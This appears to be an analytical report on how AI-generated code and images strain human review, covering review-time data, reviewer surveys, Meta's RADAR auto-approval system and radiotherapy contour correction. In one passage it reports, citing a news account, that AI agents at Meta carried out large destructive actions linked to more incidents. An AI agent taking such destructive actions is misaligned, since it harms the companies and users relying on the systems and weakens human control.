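| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
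| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A pull request therefore waits longer for a reviewer, and the review takes longer. Active review time probably includes time when the reviewer is doing other work or waiting for the author to reply. If it included only time spent reading, handling 35.7% more pull requests at 58.5% more time each would take 115% more labour, but review labour rose by only 43.4%.

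The labour figures imply a much smaller change in the attention each pull request receives. Labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by about 6%. The average pull request also grew by about 6%, so reviewers spent about as much labour per line as before. This calculation is rough because it divides one separately estimated effect by another, but it suggests that coverage needn't have fallen at these firms.

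The extra comments could mean that reviewers became more careful, or that agents gave them more to object to. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, and Woodruff reads their November results as showing that it did. Some of the comments may also have come from AI review tools, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

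Firms can't easily clear the review backlog by hiring. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new employee can read the code changes on the first day but won't know, for example, that the tax report depends on the rounding function. Subject knowledge also mattered in translation, where experts in the subject corrected more errors than people from the translation field did.

### What reviewers say has changed

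Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company where staff have wide access to AI tools. They chose most of the 24 for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people at the company who had recently commented on pull requests, and 2,590 answered between late July and late August 2026. The typical respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review.

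Among developers who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. The next table shows which problems they now encountered more or less often. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of these questions, because the researchers gave different people different parts of the survey.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
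|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked context | 20% | 47% |

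Descriptions improved, while authors became less able to answer questions about their own changes. An agent can write a fluent description of code that its user has never read. In the interviews, developers complained about authors who just passed comments to an agent and came back with whatever it produced. One reviewer used to review colleagues less strictly if they usually wrote working code, but now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's.

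In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Automated review can catch small defects, which leaves people more time for those concerns. But 56% said they spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem. In the shop example, that means asking whether the rounding function was the right place for the fix, which takes more knowledge of the program than spotting a wrong digit.

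LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that people struggle. The other 74% may include people who were fairly confident, so the result doesn't establish that they approve code they don't understand.

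### Handing the review to another AI

If people can't keep up, another AI system could do some of the reading. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used AI for review, most of them at least half the time. Most said it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%).

Yet people who used AI for review didn't find the volume any easier to handle. Newman and colleagues tested whether difficulty was related to using AI for review, seeing AI-generated comments, or how often people did each. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't, but the association was weak (effect size 0.16).

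AI review may still be useful despite this result. Overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it, and one interviewee wrote his own review agent because he could see reviews filling his whole working day. Almost everyone surveyed had also seen AI-generated comments, so there were few people to compare them with. Still, if AI review had removed most of the labour, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it among so many users.

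The AI comments also need checking. More than half of respondents said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and about as many said they were too long or complex that often. Fewer, 28%, found them difficult or slow to verify. When developers picked the two most helpful changes to their team's working practices, they most often chose having authors review their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before submitting them.

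AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers examine pull requests that introduced bugs into real projects. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for a version using Opus 4.6 five months earlier. All of these bugs had been merged, so any review they received had missed them. The test can't show whether the AI is better than people overall, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught before merging.

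Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents are already good enough to replace human reviewers, and that requiring a person to approve every agent's code creates a bottleneck and gives only the appearance of assurance. Whether he is right about assurance depends on what reviewers do when more code is waiting for review.

### Rubber stamp or slower review

Many programmers believe that reviewers have given up. "Lots of people just rubber stamp PRs [pull requests]," one interviewee told Newman and colleagues. Woodruff had also argued, in an essay that November, that most teams respond to a surge of code by approving it without really reading it. He withdrew the claim two days later, after reading Chen and Stratton's new version.

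If approval had become a formality, we would expect shorter reviews, fewer comments and, eventually, more bugs. At the 655 firms, reviews instead took longer and drew more comments, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

The bug reports are the best evidence that reviewers are doing more than falling behind. Suppose, using invented fault and catch rates, that 20 of every 100 pull requests used to be faulty and reviewers caught 80% of those, letting four through. Now 136 arrive for every 100 before, and 30% are faulty. Reviewers who still caught 80% of the faulty ones would let about eight through. To keep the number at four, they would have to catch about 90%. If there is more code of lower quality but no more bugs escape, checking must have improved, though better tests and AI reviewers could account for part of the improvement.

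Public projects show a different pattern. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tracked 669 developers in 103 repositories. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. AI may still have contributed, since developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no visible trace. These results may differ from Chen and Stratton's because a firm can assign people to review, while many public projects depend on volunteers.

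Review practice also varies between firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues, the review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Both patterns can also occur at the same firm. Suppose reviewers used to spend ten minutes on each of 100 pull requests. At Chen and Stratton's growth rates, they would now have 136 pull requests and spend 1,434 minutes reviewing them. They could spend about 10.5 minutes on each, or merge 36 unread and spend more than 14 minutes on each of the others, and the average across all 136 would be the same. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, that suggest such a split. Review times rose sharply, while the number of pull requests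 merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

On balance, the data suggest that review slowed down rather than turning into rubber-stamping, at least in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. The evidence that review became more thorough is weaker. Labour per line hardly changed, and far more of Newman and colleagues' respondents said they were less thorough than they wanted to be than said the opposite. Reviewers can spend more hours on review and still give a large, unfamiliar change less attention than it needs.

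An unchanged number of bug reports doesn't mean that production systems are as reliable as before. One serious outage can do more damage than a hundred minor bugs but may appear in Jira as a single report, and some faults stay hidden for months. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, but one of the 21 engineers they interviewed mentioned some caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

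The samples aren't typical either. Woodruff notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Newman and colleagues studied a single company, and only 9% of the people they emailed gave usable answers. Reviewers who were struggling may have been more eager to respond, or too busy to do so.

Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but it rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by setting targets for approval time, which reviewers can meet by reading less. Meta has taken a more selective approach with RADAR, which automatically approves low-risk changes.

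## Code: Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) lets Meta merge some code changes that no person has read. It picks out changes that seem unlikely to cause trouble, has a language model review most of them, and relies on engineers to undo any that go wrong. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who all work for Meta, explain how it works in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* and report results from more than 535,000 changes.

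### More code than reviewers can read

At Meta, the average change that a person merged grew by 105.9% in lines of code over one year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If both growth rates applied to the same changes, each developer would produce about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier.

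Meta (2022) reported that in early 2021 the median change spent a few hours in review, while the slowest quarter could take up to a day. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is now falling, but they don't say by how much. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review. Reviews have also slowed at many other firms.

### One change from proposal to merge

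Suppose an AI agent deletes a function that the rest of the program no longer uses. The agent belongs to RACER, Meta's tool for routine code changes, and follows a runbook, which is a prepared prompt for one type of job. It edits the code in an isolated environment, runs some checks and submits the change. RADAR then handles it in stages:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have rejected or reverted its changes. It also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
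2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to a US law on financial reporting, and anything that requires an additional review.
3. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The change proceeds only if its score is low enough.
4. A language model reads the code. It treats deleting unused code, reformatting and adding tests as safe, and logic errors and security holes as risks. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the whole change is safe, and a single sign of risk is enough to stop the approval.
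5. Automatic validation, such as running tests, must also succeed.
6. RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

Some scripts make the same fixed edit in thousands of places. A person inspects and approves the script once instead of inspecting every change it makes, so those changes can skip the risk score and the language model. When a person writes the change, RADAR may let them merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later. A change that meets stricter criteria needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

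Meta is also automating more of the search for bugs. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that writes new tests for each proposed change. It aims to write tests that fail when the new code behaves differently from the old, and it filters out probable false alarms before asking an engineer to look. In the online shop example, such a test might reveal the change in the tax totals.

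### What P5, P20 and P50 mean

RADAR's risk thresholds are percentiles, so a lower number is stricter. At P5, only the least risky 5% of changes move to the next stage. The default is P5 for changes that people write and P20 for most AI sources, while runbooks with a good safety record get P50.

P50 is a percentile in a ranking of changes by risk score, not a 50% chance of an incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested early versions of the score on about 181,000 changes from 2023, only 0.17% of which had caused an incident. A percentile doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. If Meta keeps recalculating the ranking from recent changes, P50 will still admit half of them even if they all become riskier.

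The early model used facts such as how many files a change touched, whether those files had caused incidents before, and how experienced the author was. Later versions use a language model that also reads the code. Teams can set their own thresholds, and one organisation within Meta effectively skips the risk score for bots and relies on the AI reviewer.

Meta originally developed the score to relax code freezes, periods such as holidays when it restricts changes to avoid outages. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model held back only 16% of changes during one winter freeze. Meta merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer outages. Other things may have differed between the two years, but the result suggests that the score is good at identifying risky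 changes. The merged changes still went through Meta's usual peer review, whereas RADAR uses the score to help decide whether a change can be merged without anyone reading it. Amazon's Prime Video is more cautious. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar score that is meant to flag risky changes for human review.

### Why fewer incidents don't prove better review

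RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, including more than 25,000 on its busiest day, and merged 331,720 of the total. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR takes changes that were already likely to be safe, so its results don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the half of changes that the early model ranked as riskiest contained 84.6% of those that caused incidents. The incident rate in the other half was 5.5 times lower, even though people normally reviewed both halves. With the best language model they tested, it was 7.7 times lower. RADAR's other filters widen this difference by favouring changes that can hardly break anything, such as new comments.

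The low incident rate may also depend on where the changes come from. RACER was merging only about 3,000 changes a week, a small fraction of RADAR's peak volume, so most of the changes RADAR handles must come from other sources. If many come from fixed scripts, the low rate is weak evidence about the safety of code written by an AI agent. Adams and colleagues don't report safety results for each source.

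They also divide reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, not the number it merged. If none of the roughly 204,000 changes it reviewed but didn't merge ever reached the main program, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would still be just over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first, assuming that the rates for other changes count only merged ones.

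According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined every production incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant because it addresses what human review would have added, though it is a judgement in hindsight by people at the company.

The web hosting company Vercel made a closer comparison when it introduced a similar system. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the system, in which a language model labels each pull request as high or low risk and only the high-risk ones need a human reviewer. Among the low-risk pull requests, engineers reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

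If review made no difference, both reverts would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. There is no sign that skipping review did harm, but 671 changes are too few to rule out a small increase in rare, serious faults. Engineers could also request a review when a change worried them, so the unreviewed changes may have been the safest ones.

Meta could settle the question by sending a random half of the changes RADAR has approved to human reviewers as well. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial Meta has already run on high-risk changes, in which some of the riskiest 5% were assigned an extra reviewer. This raised the share that ended up below the high-risk threshold by 9.56% and added only 0.45% to reviewing time. The threshold measures predicted risk, though, so the trial doesn't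 establish that the extra reviewers prevented incidents.

Adams and colleagues also report that safety remained stable when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier approval rate. They also don't give separate revert and incident rates for before and after the threshold was relaxed, so readers can't tell how much risk the looser threshold added.

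### How much time it saves

The paper states that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, and the paper doesn't give the two medians. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. The figure could also mean that other changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, which would be a reduction of about 77%.

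The median time spent waiting for or undergoing review was 35% lower for automatically approved changes than for changes that people reviewed. Simple changes would probably get through review faster than complicated ones anyway. Neither figure measures how many hours reviewers saved.

Vercel reports that the median low-risk pull request took half an hour to merge without review and 2.3 hours with it. Reviewers also got to large, high-risk changes sooner, after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The main argument for reviewing only selected changes is that time people don't spend on harmless changes becomes available for risky ones.

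But people also learn the code by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues consider the lost learning acceptable for now because the changes RADAR approves differ from those that people usually review, and they warn that this may change as RADAR's use expands. Since review depends on people who know the code, a company that automates too much review may eventually lack qualified reviewers for the difficult changes.

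### Undoing mistakes instead of looking for them

Meta can take more risks with unread code because it releases software in stages. A new version may first run for a small group of users or on a few machines (a canary release), where engineers monitor it for errors before releasing it more widely. If something breaks, they can revert to the old code without first working out what was wrong with the new code.

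They do have to work out which change to revert. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult when several changes reach the main program at about the same time, and automatic approval makes that more common.

In Lijo's model, inspection isn't worth the time when faults are rare enough or when a missed fault wastes little enough time. RADAR makes faults rarer by selecting safe changes, and quick reverts reduce the time a missed fault wastes. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is faulty, inspecting a change takes five minutes and repairing a fault takes ten. Inspection is then worthwhile only if a missed fault wastes more than 5,010 minutes, or about 84 hours, which is much longer than a simple revert takes.

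Paraspatki and colleagues explain that even for the riskiest changes, Meta sometimes accepts a plan for safe rollback instead of a review. The author of a code change can clear a high-risk warning either by getting an expert's approval or by adding such a plan, for example a switch that turns the new code off.

Employees at Meta still have to clean up after incidents, and this work has recently increased. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) drew on the company's internal documents. According to the summary in Cornelißen's *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (2026), major technical and security incidents rose by 40% in a year, and the time employees spent resolving them rose by 70%. That works out at about 21% more time per incident.

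RADAR may not have caused the rise. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, links it to AI agents that carried out large destructive actions. Meta (2025) also names changes to configuration settings as another large source of incidents, besides code changes, and its models for predicting the risk of configuration changes were at an earlier stage of development.

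### Faults that a revert can't mend

A revert restores the program but not the data the program has changed. If the online shop's rounding error writes wrong totals into customers' orders, reverting the code corrects only future orders, and someone still has to repair the saved ones. If the program overwrote the original prices, that person may need a backup, which won't contain orders placed since it was made.

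*The Instagram Breach Is Documented. 'AI Wrote the Code' Is Not* (Owen, 2026) describes a fault in Meta's password-reset code, which didn't check that an email address belonged to the account. Attackers used it to take over 20,225 Instagram accounts in April and May 2026. Correcting the code prevents further takeovers but can't take back private information that attackers have already copied. Owen found no public evidence that AI wrote or reviewed the faulty code.

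Engineers can't revert a faulty change in time if the fault stays hidden until it does damage. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that locked up the servers only under a particular type of load, so nobody noticed it for more than three months. Woodruff believes that people wrote and reviewed this code in the traditional way, in which case human review also missed the bug. Staged release helps only if the early stages include the conditions that trigger the fault.

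Abreu and colleagues trained the Diff Risk Score's models on whether a change had caused an incident, so a brief outage and a privacy breach counted the same. The score isn't designed to identify changes that could do irreversible damage, and it could rank a change as safe because it is unlikely to fail, even if the failure would be severe. RADAR's fixed rules and AI reviewer may catch some of the more dangerous changes.

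Vercel's classifier does consider the type of change, and it labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7% and 8% can skip human review unless another rule requires it, such as the one that protects designated files. Some of these changes are probably harmless, but a revert is least likely to repair the damage in these two categories.

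## Images: redrawing outlines and retouching generated pictures

Catalini and colleagues assume that people can check a picture in seconds. That is roughly true of a decorative illustration, which takes much longer to retouch than to check. The pattern is nearly reversed for medical scans, where clinicians correct outlines that software has drawn.

### Outlining organs for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy aims radiation at a tumour while sparing the organs around it. To plan the beams, clinicians outline the target and the nearby organs on a scan. Software now often draws the first version, and a clinician corrects it with a digital brush and eraser.

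Rerunning the software doesn't help with a bad outline, because it generally draws the same line on the same scan. The outline must therefore be corrected or redrawn by hand, and several studies have timed both. Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025), in *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, had dosimetrists, who help plan radiation doses, outline 12 organs in the head and neck. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, timed six oncologists on rectal cancer cases. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* covers ten head and neck organs, and *Evaluation of segmentation accuracy and the improvement of time effectiveness* covers the liver, spleen and kidneys.

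| Outlines | By hand | Correcting the software's version | Share of manual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 head and neck organs | 55 min | 17 min | 31% |
| Rectal cancer target and organs | 41 min | 17 min | 41% |
| Ten head and neck organs | 21 min | 9 min | 44% |
| Liver | 28 min | 15 min | 54% |
| Spleen | 9.5 min | 5.3 min | 56% (not a significant difference) |

The first row leaves out about ten minutes for processing and importing the outlines. If the dosimetrist has to wait during that time, the saving falls from 69% to 51%. Checking the outlines also reduces the saving. In *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, a prostate study, the software alone cut the time per slice by about 90%, but the saving was only 60% once a physician had checked the result.

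Outlining organs much faster may not get patients treated sooner. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) followed 626 patients in eight NHS radiotherapy departments. With software, the median time for outlining fell from three days to the same day, but review lengthened from one day to three because departments had booked review sessions at fixed times and finished outlines had to wait. Treatment began 17 days after the planning scan with software and 15 days without it, which wasn't a significant difference. The software did reduce oncologists' work. They carried out the first review of only 38% of its outlines but reviewed all the hand-drawn ones.

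### Why a scan takes longer to check than a photograph

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, often 3–5 mm apart. An organ has a separate outline on every slice it crosses, so one that is 10 cm long has 20 outlines on 5 mm slices. The reviewer compares each outline with the edge of the tissue and decides which slices the organ starts and ends on. Neighbouring outlines also have to form a plausible surface, so moving one may mean moving the next.

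If the 12 organs in Søbstad and colleagues' study averaged 20 slices each, the dosimetrist would have 240 outlines to check. In 17 minutes, they could spend an average of about four seconds on each, including any corrections.

Some faults aren't recognisable on the slices. Wang and colleagues found that their software had mistaken a pelvic muscle for a diseased lymph node; an MRI scan could have distinguished the two. The software also failed to extend the target when other scans suggested that the cancer had spread further.

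Their timings suggest that much of the work is inspecting the outlines. They tested two generations of software on 21 patients, and senior oncologists rated the unedited outlines. The outlines needed at most minor edits for 6 patients with the older version and 20 with the newer one, yet the time spent reviewing and revising fell only from 19 minutes to 15. Unless minor edits are very slow, inspection must take up a large part of those 15 minutes, and better software can't remove it while someone still checks every slice.

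Correcting an outline can be easy. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* notes that missing slices at the end of an organ are simple to add, and that small organs get poor accuracy scores but usually take little work to correct. When clinicians adapt treatment to each day's scan, the patient lies on the table while they review the outlines. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* reports that reviewing and correcting outlines added more time to these sessions than any other step.

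### How much clinicians change

In the NHS study, the first reviewer judged that 15.9% of the software's sets of outlines needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits.

*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's organ outlines with the final versions for 1,255 patients at a London hospital. Clinicians edited 85% of bladder outlines, but on average about 98% of the surface stayed within 3 mm of where the software had put it. They left 83% of spinal canal outlines untouched.

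Over 18 months, the share of all outlines that clinicians left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Software updates and changes in local practice explain part of the rise, but the share still rose when Mason and colleagues excluded the organs those changes affected. Staff said they had stopped adjusting areas that make no difference to the treatment. Mason and colleagues suspect that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, also contributed.

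Wang and colleagues found a similar shift. Before their hospital introduced the software, its organ outlines had an average overlap of 0.80 with the hand-drawn ones. Afterwards, the same version of the software had an overlap of 0.88 with the final outlines. The software hadn't changed, so the clinicians had probably moved towards it. The measure here is the Dice coefficient, which for two shapes A and B is

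2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The overlap score for two outlines is 1 when the shapes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Experts often disagree about where an organ ends, so it does no harm when they accept the software's choice among several reasonable outlines, but there is a danger that they also accept its mistakes.

### Wrong outlines that stay wrong

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, gave 13 physicians outlines of the treatment target for bladder cancer drawn by two algorithms. Each physician corrected both versions in separate sessions without knowing which algorithm had drawn them. The researchers focused on 13 patches where the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, to establish where the line should have run.

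In 151 of 169 comparisons (89.4%), the outline that started worse was still worse after correction. On average, physicians left about 70% of the original error, so a line that began 10 mm off would end up about 7 mm off. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective removed none. Physicians usually made the larger adjustment to the worse outline, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong but stopped correcting too early.

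Those patches were unusually bad, and the target can include tissue with invisible tumour cells, so it has no clear edge. A kidney outline would probably be easier to correct.

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between targets and well-defined organs in prostate cancer. The study compared two oncologists' outlines with a reference drawn by an expert panel.

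| Overlap with the reference | Prostate target | Bladder |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, correcting the software | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist, correcting the software | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For the prostate target, both oncologists were less accurate when they started from the software's outline, but the overlap between their outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when they all started from the same draft.

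Arjmandi and colleagues acknowledge that the oncologists may have consciously decided the outlines were good enough. New treatment plans based on the corrected outlines met the hospital's criteria. However, each plan seems to have been judged against the outline it was built on, which would hide an error in the outline.

Other studies found that correction matched or beat drawing by hand, probably because clinicians had a better starting point. In Søbstad and colleagues' study, the average overlap was 0.81 for the software alone, 0.85 for outlines drawn by hand and 0.86 for corrected ones. If clinicians remove only part of an error, starting from a draft nearly as good as their own work improves the final outline, while starting from a much worse one makes it less accurate.

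Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

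*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (2024) warns that reviewers may miss grossly wrong outlines because they so rarely see them, and recommends targeted checks over having experts inspect everything.

### A billion outlines without a reviewer

Outlines on ordinary photographs don't need most of this checking because a wrong one rarely hurts anybody. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) at Meta needed a huge number of outlines to train *Segment Anything*, a model that outlines objects in pictures. At first, people clicked on objects and corrected the model's outlines by hand. As the model improved, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14.

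Meta then let the model outline the objects it was confident about and asked people to add those it had missed. These were harder, and the time per outline went back up to 34 seconds. Finally, the model worked alone and produced 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million pictures. At 14 seconds each, people would have needed more than four million hours to produce that many. Meta instead had professionals correct the outlines in a sample of 500 pictures, and 94% of the outlines overlapped with the corrected versions by more than 90%. Checking a sample is enough to judge training data, but not enough for a hospital, which needs every patient's outline to be accurate.

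### Four ways to report a fault

Reviewers don't always have to repair an output for their judgement to be useful. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, compared four ways of correcting machine descriptions of the objects and activities in short video clips. A description might state that a person is carrying bags of books upstairs when the clip shows paper towels. The 136 participants fell into four groups:

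- One group only answered yes or no, which requires inspection but nothing else.
- Another selected the wrong words, which adds fault location.
- Another replaced the wrong words, which adds repair.
- The last could rewrite the description freely.

Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and rewriting took longest, with no significant difference between them. The study reports only times adjusted for clip and description length, but anyone who finished all 100 clips in the 30 minutes allowed averaged at most 18 seconds per clip.

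Rewriting received the highest quality score overall, partly because participants could earn points for adding correct details. But in the last quarter of the session its score fell below those for selecting and replacing words, probably because people were getting tired or bored.

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description was right. Without feedback, both models were 40% accurate. Yes-or-no answers raised this to 80% and 65%, replaced words to 84% and 68%, and rewritten descriptions to 90% and 75%. Most of the improvement came from yes-or-no answers, which took the least time. These results are only a rough guide, because the test used just ten clips and the models could read the person's feedback before answering.

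These participants could select a wrong word because they were correcting text about pictures, but someone correcting a picture has to point to the fault. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) collected this kind of feedback on about 18,000 generated pictures in a dataset called RichHF-18K. People marked the spots that looked implausible or didn't match the request, and the words in the request that the picture didn't depict correctly. The researchers trained a model to predict these marks, then used its predictions to choose which regions to regenerate.

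### Regenerating part of a picture

Suppose a generated portrait is fine except for a left hand with six fingers. A common way to repair it works like this:

1. The person paints over the hand. The painted area is called the mask.
2. The software converts the picture into a compressed grid of numbers, which is faster to process than the full set of pixels.
3. It replaces the masked part of the grid with random noise.
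4. An image model removes the noise in many small steps, guided by a short description of the hand. After each step, the software restores the area outside the mask from the original, so that the new hand has to fit the wrist and the lighting.
5. The software converts the grid back into pixels and blends the edges of the mask.
6. The person checks the new hand and tries again if it is still wrong.

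The model redraws everything under the mask, so a ring or the pattern on a sleeve may change along with the fingers. A smaller mask protects more of the picture but leaves the model less room to draw a natural hand. Converting the picture to the grid and back can also blur small lettering outside the mask. The software can prevent this by pasting the original pixels back there, but that can leave a visible seam.

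A mask can also protect parts of the image that need to change. If a six-fingered hand casts a shadow on a table outside the mask, regenerating the hand with five fingers leaves the six-fingered shadow unchanged.

### Editing by written instruction

It is easier to write "give her left hand five fingers" and let the software find the hand. The model takes the picture and the instruction and generates a complete new picture. It has learned from pairs of pictures, one before and one after an edit, to leave alone whatever the instruction doesn't mention, but in a basic system other parts of the picture may still change.

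Someone who edits a picture by instruction doesn't have to paint a mask, but has to re-check the whole picture against the original. In an example from *Agent Banana* (2026), the instruction was to change the colours of a small cooler. Some editors also changed its shape or position, some lowered the picture's resolution, and some didn't apply the new colour.

Newer methods combine written instructions with masks. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes one that identifies the region the instruction refers to and protects the rest, which reduces unwanted changes. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses SAM 3, a successor to Meta's 2023 model, to mark the region to edit. It measures preservation as the share of pixels outside that region that barely change.

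### What current editors preserve

*Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 1,573 edits to pictures of charts, diagrams, web pages and similar material. GPT-Image-2 edits the picture directly. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, rebuilds the picture as code, changes the code and generates a new picture from it. Both received only the picture and an instruction. Scores run from 0 to 1.

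| | GPT-Image-2 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change | 0.730 | 0.825 |
| Other changes that follow from it | 0.527 | 0.698 |
| Preservation of everything else | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| Average time | 154 s | 810 s |

A chart contains many details, so it can often lose at least one even when the preservation score is 0.916. If each of ten details had an independent 91.6% chance of surviving, all ten would survive only 42% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise the 42% figure.

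Both systems did worst on changes that follow from the requested one. In one task, a dashboard shows readings of 42, 74, 86 and 95, with an alert for anything above 80. If the threshold is raised to 90, 86 should no longer trigger an alert, and the alert count should fall from two to one. A system that changes only the threshold produces a chart that looks finished but is wrong. Guo and colleagues found that both kinds of system did better when the instruction spelled out such consequences. But the person then has to work them out, which is much of the labour the tool was supposed to save.

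An edited photograph can also look good but miss part of the request. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into a checklist. In one example, the editor made a pair of boots silver, as requested, but missed a ceramic ornament. The picture got full marks for visual quality and preservation, but 1.95 out of 5 overall because of the missed change.

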